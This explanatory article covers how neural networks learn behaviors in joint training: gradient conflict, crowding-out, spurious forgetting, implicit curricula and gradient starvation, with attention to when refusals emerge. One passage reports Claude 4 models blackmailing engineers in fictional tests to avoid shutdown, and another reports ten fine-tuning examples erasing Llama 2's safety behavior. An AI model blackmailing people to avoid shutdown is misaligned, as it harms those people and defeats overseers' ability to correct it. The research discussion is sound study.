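# Which behaviors a neural network learns first, and whether they crowd out others trained at the same time

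## What happens when one network is trained on several behaviors at once?

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers train the network instead of writing its rules by hand. They start from random settings and adjust them, example after example, until the outputs are good enough. Most networks have to learn many behaviors this way. For example, the single network behind a chatbot should write grammatical sentences, solve equations, operate software and refuse to help someone build a weapon.

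A network trained on several behaviors at once learns some early and others late, and an early one may hold back a late one. A behavior is crowded out when the network learns it later or less strongly because it was also learning another behavior, even though the data for the crowded-out behavior stayed the same. Crowding-out matters for AI safety because developers often teach a model to refuse harmful requests in the same training runs that teach it to code and reason.

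### One update, many behaviors

A network's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it. Beam, a language model from the company Reflection, has 501.3 billion of them, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). To train a network, developers choose a loss, a number that is large when the outputs are bad and small when they are good. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. The gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. An update moves the parameters a small distance in the opposite direction, and training consists of many such updates. During training, developers save copies of the network, called checkpoints. A learning curve plots the network's score on a test from one checkpoint to the next.

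Joint training means training one network on several behaviors in the same period. Each behavior has its own loss, and the standard objective, as *CRLoMTL* (2026) gives it, is a weighted sum:

L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₙLₙ

The gradient of this sum is the weighted sum of the separate gradients. Each parameter therefore gets one adjustment per update, and that adjustment changes every behavior that depends on the parameter.

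The weights often depend on how much data each behavior has, or even on how long the answers are, rather than on numbers somebody chose. In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained language models to judge which of two answers is better in math, code and safety. Math judgments made up 63% of the text the model generated in training and safety judgments 15%, so math dominated the average. When they rescaled the three domains to fixed shares, accuracy was 3.4 points higher on code and 2.5 points higher on safety, and hardly changed on math.

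### The stages of a language model's training

Language models are trained in several stages, each with its own objective. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a large collection of text. According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), this is where the model gains knowledge of language, factual information and the beginnings of reasoning. The resulting base model continues text well but does not reliably do what a user asks.

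The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the network learns to reproduce good answers to sample requests so that it will follow instructions in a conversation. Reinforcement learning (RL) comes after that. The network writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and each update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) lists human preferences, mathematical reasoning and tool use among RL's targets. RL updates follow the gradient uphill because they raise a reward instead of lowering a loss, but the rest of the argument stays the same.

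Safety behavior shares its training stages with other behaviors. Reflection trained refusals into Beam by supervised fine-tuning and again by RL. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes starting earlier, with synthetic documents that resemble pretraining text and explain how Claude should behave. The share of safety data can be small. Reflection trained one copy of Beam for safety and alignment and later merged it with a copy trained for capabilities. Even in the safety copy, safety examples made up only 1.6% of the fine-tuning data and 5% of the RL mix.

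A pipeline like this trains some behaviors together and others in sequence. Behaviors trained in the same stage share every update, so they may crowd each other out. From one stage to the next, the network may lose behaviors it is no longer trained on. Developers often mix behaviors within a stage to avoid that loss. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that training on one domain after another eroded gains in the earlier domains, so the developers trained on reasoning, coding, agent and general tasks at the same time. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) gives the same reason for a joint first stage of RL. That model's software engineering training had a separate later stage because those tasks run too slowly to share a schedule with the others.

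### When two gradients conflict

A network with two parameters is enough to show how training one behavior can set another back. Suppose the loss for some capability has gradient (3, 0) and the loss for a safety behavior has gradient (−1, 1). Lowering the first parameter improves the capability but worsens the safety behavior, which improves when the first parameter goes up and the second goes down.

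The dot product measures the disagreement by multiplying the gradients entry by entry and adding the results: 3 × (−1) + 0 × 1 = −3. Dividing by the lengths of the two arrows, 3 and √2, gives the cosine of the angle between them, about −0.71. A cosine of 1 means the gradients point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. A negative value is usually called gradient conflict, and *Proactive Gradient Conflict Mitigation in Multi-Task Learning* (2024) uses this definition.

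With equal weights, the joint gradient is (3, 0) + (−1, 1) = (2, 1). An update with a step size of 0.01 lowers the first parameter by 0.02 and the second by 0.01. The capability loss falls by 0.06, since 3 × (−0.02) = −0.06. The safety loss rises by 0.01, since (−1) × (−0.02) + 1 × (−0.01) = +0.01. Training on safety alone with the same step size would have lowered the safety loss by 0.02.

Su and colleagues write out the general rule. For two behaviors, with η for the step size and g for a gradient, it reads:

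change in L₁ ≈ −η [ w₁ (g₁ · g₁) + w₂ (g₁ · g₂) ]

The first term in the brackets is the progress that a behavior makes from its own gradient, and it is never negative. The second is the contribution of the other behavior. A behavior loses ground when the second term is negative and larger than the first, which depends on the weights and on the lengths of the arrows as well as on the angle. Small changes to the example make this plain:

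| Situation | Joint gradient | Change in capability loss | Change in safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | (2, 1) | −0.06 | +0.01 |
| Safety weight doubled | (1, 2) | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Equal weights, capability nearly learned: its gradient has shrunk to (0.5, 0) | (−0.5, 1) | +0.0025 | −0.015 |

The cosine is −0.71 in every row, so conflict alone does not determine which behavior suffers, or whether either does. With a doubled safety weight, both losses fall, though more slowly than they could. The last row also suggests that a setback can end as the network masters the capability, because the capability's gradient shrinks and the safety behavior starts to improve.

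The rule holds only for small steps, because the gradients change as the parameters move. A single conflicting update is therefore weak evidence of how a long training run will end.

### Four things that look alike on a learning curve

Suppose a developer tests a model halfway through training and finds that it rarely refuses harmful requests. The low refusal rate has at least four possible explanations, and the right remedy depends on which one is correct.

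A behavior that seems crowded out may only be delayed. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) mathematically analyzes a toy model in which two tasks share one parameter and their gradients have a cosine of −0.5 throughout. Progress on one task can set the other back, sometimes nearly halting its learning. But the only stable end point of training is where the network has learned both. Someone who stopped training early would see a failure that more training would have fixed.

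Lasting suppression looks like a delay at first, but the behavior levels off below what it would have reached alone. Su and colleagues trained a model to judge math, code and safety together. It improved more slowly on math than a model trained only on math, and it leveled off at a lower score. A finite run can't rule out a very long delay, so "lasting" here means that the gap remains after the learning curve flattens.

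A model can forget a behavior only if it learned it first. For example, it might refuse requests at an earlier checkpoint, then lose that ability as training moves on to something else. An evaluator with only one checkpoint cannot tell whether the model forgot the behavior or never learned it. Testing earlier checkpoints shows whether the behavior was once present, but not whether the later drop is a true loss.

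A behavior that seems to have been lost often has not been, because a network can have learned something that its ordinary outputs do not show. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, taught a small model facts about invented people, trained it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on a new group of people. Within 150 updates, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To test whether the facts were gone, they briefly retrained saved copies of the model on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. One person's birthday can't be inferred from another's, so a model that had lost the facts would have scored near zero. The copy saved at the end of training on the new group scored 96% after this retraining.

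They ran a similar check on refusals. Ten examples that taught Llama 2, a chat model from Meta, to adopt an obedient new identity cut its safety score from 100% to 0%, and ten examples of refusals brought the score back to about 99%. This is weaker evidence that the old behavior had survived, because refusing is a simple rule compared with a list of birthdays, and ten examples might have taught it again from scratch.

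Sometimes the hidden knowledge comes back without any such help. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on two sets of facts, then on new facts whose answers resembled those of only one set. Recall of the other set collapsed, partly recovered even though those facts never reappeared in training, and then slowly declined. They traced the collapse to a shift that moved the internal representations of all the old facts in the same direction, toward the new answers. Subtracting the shift eliminated the collapse. The slow decline at the end was real forgetting, caused by an accumulation of changes specific to each fact. Two checkpoints could therefore have the same recall score, one because of the shift and the other because of real forgetting.

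The gap can also appear while a network is first learning a behavior. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024) reports that when experimenters intervened on generative models' internal activity or worded prompts more forcefully, the models could produce a desired output well before they did so in response to ordinary prompts. A behavior's emergence time, the first checkpoint at which it passes a fixed score, therefore depends partly on the test.

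### The comparison that would prove crowding-out

To tell whether one behavior held back another, we need to know what would have happened without the other behavior, which none of these curves shows alone. A clean test is to train two networks from the same starting parameters on the same examples of the behavior in question, say 10,000 harmful requests with refusals, and to train one of them on 90,000 coding problems as well. If that network learns to refuse later, or its refusals end up weaker, coding has crowded them out. Schaul and colleagues propose essentially this check, training a separate network for each task on the same fixed data.

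Runs should be compared after the network has seen the same number of examples of the behavior in each. If a mixed run is instead compared with a refusals-only run of equal length, the refusals-only network will have seen ten times as many refusals, and it might be ahead only because of the extra practice. In RL the network produces its own training data, so even two runs with identical prompts can end up training on different data, which is why Schaul and colleagues ask for fixed data.

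Training on one behavior sometimes helps another, but a shared network can also do worse than separate ones. Multi-task learning researchers have long called this negative transfer. It differs from gradient conflict, and *Do Text-to-Text Multi-Task Learners Suffer from Task Conflict?* (2022) called the relationship between the two poorly understood.

Su and colleagues ran something close to the clean test. They trained on math alone, then on math and code, then on math, code and safety, using the same math dataset throughout. Adding code did little harm. Adding safety data lowered math accuracy by 2.96 points, to below that of the model trained on math alone. Here the safety data crowded out a capability, whereas people who worry about AI safety usually have in mind capability training crowding out safety. The models had 7 billion parameters and were used to judge other models' answers, so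 the result does not carry over directly to a chatbot's own behavior.

A fixed order of learning is much weaker evidence that behaviors crowd each other out. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) tracked a set of simple skills in four families of language models and found that they emerged in nearly the same order across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 (1 would mean identical orders). Skills that combine others mostly came after their components. But a skill may come late because it is hard, because examples of it are rare, or because it builds on something the network has yet to learn. In each case, it would come just as late, or later, if the early skills were missing from the data. Schaul and colleagues make a related point about simplified linear networks, which learn the patterns in their data one after another, strongest first. They note that it is unclear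 whether learning one pattern undoes progress on the next or whether the strong signal just drowns out the weak one for a while.

### Why the timing matters for safety

If a model learns safety behavior late, or if capability training crowds that behavior out, then for part of training the model can do harmful things but does not yet refuse to. Gaps in the safety data can have the same effect. Kutasov and colleagues investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down. They considered whether training had accidentally rewarded such behavior, but concluded that the main cause was missing safety data. Nearly all of the safety data consisted of chats, although the models had learned to act on their own with software tools.

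The result of a safety test depends on when in training the model is tested. During RL, the safety copy of Beam became 8.3% better at refusing harmful requests and 10.5% worse at answering harmless ones, relative to its fine-tuned starting point. When Reflection then merged it with the capability copy, refusals of harmful requests fell by 4.4% and answers to harmless ones rose by 9.9%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes the same pattern in each round of the model's development. An evaluator who tested only at the end of RL would have overestimated how often the finished model refuses both harmful and harmless requests.

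## Which skills does a network learn first, and why?

Language models learn simple skills in a nearly fixed order. They learn to copy text, then to translate it, and then to work through several steps of arithmetic. Nobody plans this order, since pretraining text isn't sorted from easy to hard. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* calls it an implicit curriculum and traces it through the pretraining of ten models.

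### An order that models share

The researchers wrote 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones. Turning "run" into "running" is a simple task, and so is putting a word in capitals. Turning "run" into "RUNNING" is a composite task because it combines the two. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the expected one exactly.

The models had between 410 million and 13 billion parameters and came from four families with public checkpoints: OLMo-2, OLMo-3, Pythia and LLM360. The researchers tested about 20 checkpoints of each model from the first trillion tokens of pretraining. The threshold for emergence in the main analysis was 80% accuracy. The order was roughly this:

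| Order | Skill | Example input | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest | Copying | gTpigTHK | gTpigTHK |
| | Changing case | b | B |
| | Changing word forms | run | running |
| | Translating a word | hello | bonjour |
| Latest | Multistep arithmetic | Start with 10, subtract 3, then multiply by 4 | 28 |

The networks also learned early to work out whom a pronoun refers to, at least in easy sentences. They learned most of the harder reasoning tasks late, along with many of the composite tasks.

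Across all 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation ranged from .64 to .93, with a mean of .81. It was highest between the two largest OLMo-2 models and lowest between the largest OLMo-2 model and the smallest Pythia. One of the two LLM360 models learned mostly from ordinary text and the other from a mixture heavy in code. Their correlation was still .87, so the order is not specific to one dataset.

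None of the 91 tasks tests a safety behavior. The checkpoints also come from pretraining, before the stages in which developers usually teach a model to refuse. We therefore can't tell from this study whether a model learns to refuse before or after it learns the skills that make it dangerous.

### The order depends on how emergence is defined

An absolute threshold, such as 80% accuracy, is the same for every model. A relative threshold is a share of the best score a particular model reaches on a task. Suppose one model peaks at 20% accuracy on translation and another at 95%. With a relative threshold of 80%, translation emerges at 16% accuracy in the weak model and at 76% in the strong one. With an absolute threshold of 80%, it never emerges in the weak model.

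The shared order largely disappears when the researchers switch to relative thresholds. They compared four definitions on 36 pairs of models:

| A skill emerges when the model first reaches | Mean correlation | Lowest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% accuracy | .86 | .60 |
| 80% accuracy, for three checkpoints in a row | .79 | .60 |
| 50% of its own best score | .53 | .09 |
| 80% of its own best score | .50 | .08 |

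The researchers suggest that a weak model can pass a relative threshold on a task it still can't usefully do, so the order in which it passes these thresholds is partly noise. On this view, models share the order in which skills start to work.

Another possible reason is that the study ties all the tasks a model never masters for last place. Composites that involve spelling a word backwards, for example, usually stayed at zero throughout training. Two models that fail the same tasks will agree about the bottom of the ranking, so some of the .81 may reflect which tasks are too hard for these models rather than which they learn first.

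### Parts usually come before wholes

If skills build on each other, a composite skill should not emerge before its parts. This held in 54 of 76 cases. The composite emerged before one of its parts in 19 cases and before both in three. The count slightly favors the hypothesis because a composite that emerged at the same checkpoint as its parts counted as a success.

All three of the strongest exceptions involved giving a first letter. In the sample item for the simple version, the model has to find the first letter of a whole sentence, while the composites start from a single word, so the simple version may just have been the harder test. A model can also learn a composite without first learning its parts. "RUNNING" appears in ordinary text, so a model could learn it as a word of its own before learning to capitalize. The researchers say that their division into parts and composites describes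 how they built the tasks and may not match the steps inside the network.

They also looked for the order in the models' internal activity. For each task, they averaged the model's internal activity at the end of prompts it answered correctly. This average is a list of numbers, called a function vector, that represents the task inside the model. They then set aside one composite task's learning curve and estimated it from the curves of the other tasks, relying most on tasks with similar vectors.

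The estimated curves had roughly the right shape. The average R², where 1 means that two curves rise and fall together exactly, was between .68 and .84 depending on the model. R² also varied a lot between tasks. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, it was .99 for translating French into capitalized English and .51 for translating English into capitalized French. When the researchers estimated the curves from only the simple tasks, the average error grew by 13.5 percentage points of accuracy. Composites therefore share something that their parts lack, perhaps the chaining of one operation to another.

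This method mostly reconstructs a learning curve rather than forecasting it, because extracting a function vector requires correct answers from the model, which must therefore already solve the composite task at least sometimes. A developer could not use it to predict when a model will acquire a dangerous skill that no checkpoint has yet shown.

### From common words to longer contexts

Models show the same kind of regularity in how they predict single words. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Most were transformers, the standard design for language models, but the researchers also trained models of two other designs, Mamba and RWKV.

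Researchers tried to reproduce each model's word probabilities from three simple measures: how common the word is, its n-gram probability, and how close its meaning is to that of its context. The n-gram probability comes from counting how often the word follows the few words before it (four words, for a 5-gram).

Early in training, a model's predictions mostly follow word frequency, so it favors words like "the" almost regardless of context. Its predictions then depend less on word frequency and more on 5-gram probabilities, which estimate the next word from the previous four. Later, the relative influence of the two stabilizes. Models went through these stages in the same order, though the timing varied.

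At their peak, the three measures together explained between 86% and 98% of the variation in word probabilities, depending on the model. The peak came early, when a model had learned little beyond which words are common. The share then fell, most of all in the largest models, but apart from the very first steps it stayed above half. The largest Pythia models began to beat smaller ones on standard benchmarks only as this share was falling.

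When the influence of 5-grams rose, that of word frequency usually fell, and Michaelov and colleagues see "some degree of competition or incompatibility" between them. This may not be crowding-out, because word frequency is a cruder way of making the same prediction, and a network gains less from it once it can use longer contexts. Word frequency also kept some influence. Even late in training, the models gave common words more probability than the 5-gram counts would justify.

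Frequency affects individual words in a similar way. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2024) followed predictions of a million tokens through five training runs. The models learned frequent tokens earlier and were less likely to forget them.

But frequency in the data does not alone determine what a network learns first. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, studied how GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, learns which nouns go with which verbs. For example, a person is likely after "gave it to the" and a place after "walked to the". A network could learn this for each verb separately or for whole groups of verbs at once. GPT-2 separated giving verbs from motion verbs about 50 training steps before it distinguished verbs within either group. In another pair of groups, the two changes began together. When Jian and Manning just counted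 which words followed each verb in the same text, differences between individual verbs appeared first. Something about how the network learns must therefore have caused it to pick up the general pattern before the details.

### Why strong patterns come first

Mathematicians can work out the learning order exactly for deep linear networks, a very simple kind of network that Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) analyzed in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*. The smallest version multiplies its input by one table of weights to get the activity of a hidden layer, then multiplies that by a second table to get the output. A single table could compute the same thing, but the extra layer changes how the network learns.

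For example, such a network could be trained to list the properties of animals and plants. Its data contains several patterns, each linking a feature of the inputs to a feature of the outputs. A strong pattern might separate animals from plants, and a weaker one birds from fish. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits the data into patterns like these and gives each a strength s.

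For one pattern, let a be the weight from the input to the hidden layer and b the weight from the hidden layer to the output. The strength that the network has learned so far is u = ab, and training should bring it to s. The loss for this pattern is ½(s − ab)². With very small steps, gradient descent changes the weights at these rates:

τ da/dt = b(s − ab)

τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

Here τ sets the time scale and gets larger as the learning rate gets smaller. Each weight grows in proportion to the other, so when both are tiny, neither grows quickly. If the two start out equal, they stay equal, and the learned strength follows

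τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Growth is slow at first because u is small, fastest when u is half of s, and slow again near the end. Solving the equation gives the time the pattern takes to grow from u₀ to u_f:

t = (τ/2s) ln[ u_f(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u_f)) ]

The s in front of the logarithm means that a pattern three times as strong takes roughly a third of the time. Take u₀ = 0.001. A pattern with s = 3 reaches 90% of its full strength at about 1.7τ, and one with s = 1 gets there at about 4.6τ. Between those times the curves look like this:

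| Time | Pattern with s = 3 | Pattern with s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0τ | 12% learned | 1% learned |
| 1.7τ | 90% | 3% |
| 2.4τ | almost 100% | 11% |
| 3.5τ | almost 100% | 52% |
| 4.6τ | almost 100% | 91% |

The network learns the weak pattern independently of the strong one, though the curves might suggest that it has to finish the strong one first. The equation for the weak pattern has no term for the strong one, so the weak pattern would still take 4.6τ if we deleted the strong one from the data. The network therefore learns the patterns in a strict order here, but neither crowds out the other.

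The patterns stay independent only because Saxe and colleagues chose starting weights that give each pattern its own direction in the hidden layer. With random starting weights, the directions overlap, and the equations gain extra terms that push them apart. In simulations, this competition delayed learning somewhat, but the simple formula was still a good approximation.

The size of the hidden layer matters more. If the layer has room for only one pattern, the network ends up with the strongest, which permanently crowds out weaker patterns that the network could have learned alone.

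The formula also assumes that the input features are uncorrelated, and real networks are not linear. Saxe and colleagues found similar curves when they trained a nonlinear network on the same task, but they warn that the similarity probably depends on the problem.

### Frequent skills, and what the optimizer does with rare ones

A pattern's strength adds up over the training examples, so common patterns tend to be strong. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, build a theory of language models on this idea. They suppose that a model's knowledge consists of many separate skills, each either learned or not, and that the model first learns the skills that help with the most predictions.

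In the theory, the frequency of the kth most common skill is proportional to 1/k^(α+1), and the number of training steps needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency. With α = 0.4, the tenth skill comes up about 25 times less often than the most common one and takes about 25 times as long to learn. The network may learn each skill suddenly, but because it learns thousands of them at different times, the average loss falls smoothly.

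Michaud and colleagues tested this on 500 small puzzles of equal difficulty, with frequencies that followed the formula. In each puzzle, the network had to determine whether the sum of three particular bits in a string of 100 was odd or even. It learned the puzzles roughly from most to least frequent. The loss on each puzzle stayed flat for a while and then dropped, while the average loss across all puzzles declined smoothly. This is good evidence that frequency alone can produce an order, since nothing else distinguished the puzzles.

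Skills are harder to separate in language. When Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes, they found some tokens that models suddenly became able to predict at a certain size. But predictions of most tokens improved at several sizes, as if they drew on many skills. The theory allows for this, but such overlap would make individual skills hard to find or count.

How long a rare skill takes to learn also depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns a gradient into an update. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on two such puzzles, one ten times rarer than the other. The rare one took only about twice as long to learn, and the network began making fast progress on it just as it finished the common one, a pattern they call the Domino effect.

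Suppose a common skill has the gradient (0.9, 0.9) and a rare one has (0.1, −0.1). Their dot product is 0, so the gradients don't conflict. Plain gradient descent moves the parameters in proportion to the joint gradient, (1.0, 0.8), and the rare skill improves exactly as much as it would if trained alone.

Now suppose the optimizer keeps only the sign of each number. The signs of the joint gradient are (+, +), the same as for the common skill alone, so the rare skill gains nothing (0.1 × 1 + (−0.1) × 1 = 0). Once the network has learned the common skill and that skill's gradient has faded, the signs become (+, −), and the network learns the rare skill at full speed.

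Without the common skill, this optimizer would have started learning the rare one immediately. The common skill therefore temporarily crowds out the rare one, even though their gradients never conflict. The network can still learn the rare skill sooner than under plain gradient descent, which trains it throughout but always in small steps.

Liu and colleagues confirmed this in an idealized model with two skills whose gradients are at right angles. With plain gradient descent, the rare skill's learning time grew in proportion to its rarity. With the sign-based optimizer, the rare skill never took more than about twice as long to learn as the common one. Adam, the usual choice for language models, fell in between.

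They also propose a formula for how skills share the available progress. If p is a skill's frequency and r is the part of it still to be learned, its speed is proportional to

p₁r₁ / (p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + … + N₀)

where N₀ stands for progress that noise wastes. At the start, with frequencies of 0.9 and 0.1 and little waste, the rare skill gets about a tenth of the progress. When the common skill is finished, the rare one gets nearly all of it. In contrast to the linear network, each skill's speed here depends on all the others. But this formula is a description that Liu and colleagues fitted to small simulations, and nobody has shown that it holds for the skills of a full-sized language model.

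### Prerequisites can speed up what comes later

When a late skill builds on an early one, the early skill helps the late one instead of crowding it out.

*SGD Learning on Neural Networks* (2023) gives a precise version of this for functions that depend on a few of many inputs. Its central quantity, the leap, is the largest number of new inputs that the network has to find at once. Suppose there are 100 inputs, each equal to 1 or −1, and the correct output is x₁x₂x₃. Knowing only one or two of the inputs doesn't help predict the output, so the network must find all three together, and the leap is 3. If the correct output is x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, the network can find x₁ first, then x₂, then x₃, so the leap is only 1, although the function looks more complicated.

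The paper conjectures that with d inputs, learning time grows roughly as d to the power of the leap, or as d² if the leap is less than 2. For 100 inputs, the learning time would be on the order of a million for x₁x₂x₃ and 10,000 for the longer sum. The paper proves a version of the conjecture for some functions in two-layer networks, under extra assumptions about the training procedure.

In language models, most evidence that early learning helps comes from training on one thing after another. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained a model with 254 million parameters first on symbolic logic proofs, then on about 100 billion tokens of ordinary text. Between the two stages, they discarded the parts of the network tied to logical symbols, so only its inner layers carried anything over. They then tested the model on 17 of the tasks from the implicit-curriculum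 study.

The logic-trained model reached an average accuracy of 80% after 36 billion fewer tokens of text than a model that started from random weights. The logic training took about 2.5 billion tokens. At the end, the logic-trained model averaged 87.4% and the model that started from random weights averaged 77.3%. A model that started with sorting and similar procedures instead of proofs averaged 76.8%, so the benefit depended on what the model had practiced. Cheng and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one of their pretrained variants could master, which may slightly favor those variants.

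The two models differed by ten points in skills but only about 1% in perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. A developer who tracked only the overall loss would have missed most of the difference in skills.

### Learning in stages

Deep linear networks learn in stages, with plateaus between bursts of progress. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extends this account to other architectures. A saddle is a set of parameter values where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some directions, much as the top of a mountain pass is level but slopes down on two sides. Near a saddle the gradient is tiny, so training slows and the learning curve flattens.

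Zhang and colleagues show that large networks contain saddles that correspond to the best solutions of smaller ones. For example, a network with 100 units can behave as if it had only one, and settle near the best solution possible with one unit. To improve further, it has to use a second unit. It drifts away from the saddle, improves quickly, and approaches the next saddle, where it behaves like a network with two units. This can repeat until the network fits the data.

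Two mechanisms can bring units into use gradually. Linear networks do this because they learn strong patterns in the data faster than weak ones. In a simplified form of attention, the component transformers use to relate words to one another, it results from differences in the random starting weights. Each unit grows at a rate that increases with the square of its size, so a small lead becomes a large one. For example, if two weights start at 0.010 and 0.009 and each grows at a rate equal to its square, the smaller is only about 0.08 when the larger reaches 1.

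Zhang and colleagues used simulations to test the different predictions that follow from these mechanisms. When they made all the patterns equally strong, the plateaus between patterns disappeared in the linear network but not in the attention network. When they added units, the attention network learned faster and the linear one hardly changed. Stages can therefore appear even when no pattern is stronger than the rest, and a plateau alone is not enough to identify its cause.

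Networks that start with large random weights generally do not learn in the way this theory describes, and networks built from tanh units, a common type of nonlinear unit, probably do not either. Zhang and colleagues analyzed the course of training only for two-layer networks. They saw similar stages in simulations of deeper networks, but how the theory would apply to a full transformer with dozens of layers is still conjecture.

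### What "simple" leaves undefined

The common summary that networks learn simple things first is only useful if we can tell what is simple without looking at what came first, and the theories measure simplicity differently. Zhang and colleagues count the units a solution needs, which are attention heads in one network design and bends in a graph in another. In *SGD Learning on Neural Networks* the leap plays a similar role, and by that measure a long formula can be easier than a short one. Michaelov and colleagues count the preceding words a prediction takes into account. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* points out that such definitions describe mathematical functions and give no way to measure the complexity of a task like translation.

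Simplicity is also confounded with frequency and prerequisites. Copying is simple, but it is also useful throughout ordinary text and part of other skills. Researchers cannot separate these causes just by watching models learn, but they can by varying one and holding the others fixed, as Michaud and colleagues did with puzzle frequency. Nobody has done this for the 91 tasks of the implicit curriculum.

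The problem is worse for safety behaviors. A network might learn very early to refuse every request that contains the word "bomb", because that takes a single cue. Distinguishing a chemistry student's question about explosives from an attacker's takes much more than one cue, but a developer might call both behaviors "refusing harmful requests". To predict when either will emerge, we would need to know how many units it requires, how strong its pattern is in the training data and which other skills it builds on. Researchers have measured these properties mainly in toy problems that they designed themselves.

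## When does an early-learned behavior block a later one?

A model that learns to refuse every request containing the word "bomb" may never learn to judge what a request is for, even if its training data would allow it to. One possible cause is gradient starvation. In supervised training, where each example comes with its correct output, an example produces almost no gradient once the network handles it correctly, so little is left for learning a second way to handle it.

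### How one feature uses up the gradient

A feature is a property of the input that helps predict the output. Suppose a network labels requests as harmful or harmless, and let m be its margin on an example: the logarithm of the odds it gives to the correct label. The usual loss for this task is the logistic loss:

L = log(1 + e^(−m))

The slope of this loss with respect to m is −1/(1 + e^m). By the chain rule, the example's gradient is that slope times the gradient of m, so 1/(1 + e^m) scales the entire training signal from the example.

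| Margin m | Probability given to the correct label | Gradient factor |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | 0.95 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.12 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0067 |

At a margin of 5, the factor is about 75 times smaller than at 0. This is true whichever feature produced the margin, so if the word "bomb" alone has brought it to 5, every other useful feature of that request also gets about 75 times less signal. A language model chooses its next token from many options instead of two, but the factor for the correct token still shrinks as its probability approaches 1.

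A model with two weights shows how much an early-learned feature can hold back a later one. Let the margin be m = 3w₁ + w₂, where the first feature is three times as strong as the second. Both features indicate the correct label in every example. The weights start at zero and follow the gradient in very small steps. When the margin reaches 5, the second feature contributes only 0.5 of it. Given an example with only the second feature, the model would be 62% confident in the correct label. If it had trained without the first feature for the same length of time, it would be 93% confident.

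This is crowding-out, since the data for the second feature is the same in both runs. The suppression is technically a delay, because w₂ never stops growing, but it is permanent in practice. With both features present, the second would take over a billion times as long to reach 93%.

Saxe and colleagues' linear network could learn its patterns independently because its input features were uncorrelated. Here, the two features always occur together. Neither pushes a weight in the wrong direction, so a check for negative cosines would find none.

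### From rare features to shortcuts

The term "gradient starvation" comes from Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. They analyzed a class in which every example has one feature and only some have a second. Neither feature occurs outside the class, so either one is enough to identify it. Under strong assumptions, they proved that if a fraction λ of the examples contain the second feature, the log-odds it produces on its own are at most λ times those of the common feature.

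Suppose training stops when the network is 99.99% confident in every example. If half the examples contain the rare feature, the network can be at most 99% confident when it sees that feature alone. If a tenth do, the limit is 72%, and if a hundredth do, it is 52%, barely better than a guess. Rarity slows learning even without competition, but here the common feature also makes the network confident enough to end training before it has learned the rare one well.

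Tachet des Combes and colleagues brightened photographs of dogs, darkened photographs of cats, and trained a network to tell them apart. It classified every altered test image correctly but only 43.2% of the untouched ones, which is worse than guessing. The whiskers and ears were still in the training images, but the network had relied on brightness. Researchers use the term "shortcut" for a feature like this, which works on the training data but fails elsewhere.

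Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, developed a fuller theory and a remedy. Their simplest experiment trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network learned a curved boundary that used both the horizontal and the vertical position. When they shifted the data slightly to open a narrow gap between the groups, the network used only the horizontal position, and its boundary ran very close to some of the points. Longer training, a different optimizer, other architectures and the usual methods against overfitting did not help.

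One theorem covers very wide networks, whose outputs are almost linear in their parameters, and two features that partly share examples. In this setting, making the stronger feature even stronger reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one.

The remedy, called spectral decoupling, adds a penalty for large outputs. With a small constant c, the loss for each example becomes

log(1 + e^(−m)) + (c/2)m²

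Very large margins now raise the loss, so training pushes every example toward the same moderate margin. A shortcut rarely gives all examples equal margins, and the network can use other features to even them out.

Pezeshki and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits whose color usually indicated the correct label in training and the wrong one in testing. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training and 68.4% with the penalty. A network trained on grayscale images reached 73.0%. The penalized network had still learned to use color, but its color-based predictions were less confident, so the digit's shape could override them.

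In a second test, networks classified hair color in photographs of celebrities. Blond men made up less than 1% of the training images. Accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 40% to 83%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. These results are probably better than a developer could expect in practice, because the researchers tuned the digit experiment using the test conditions, and the hair experiment had four settings to tune.

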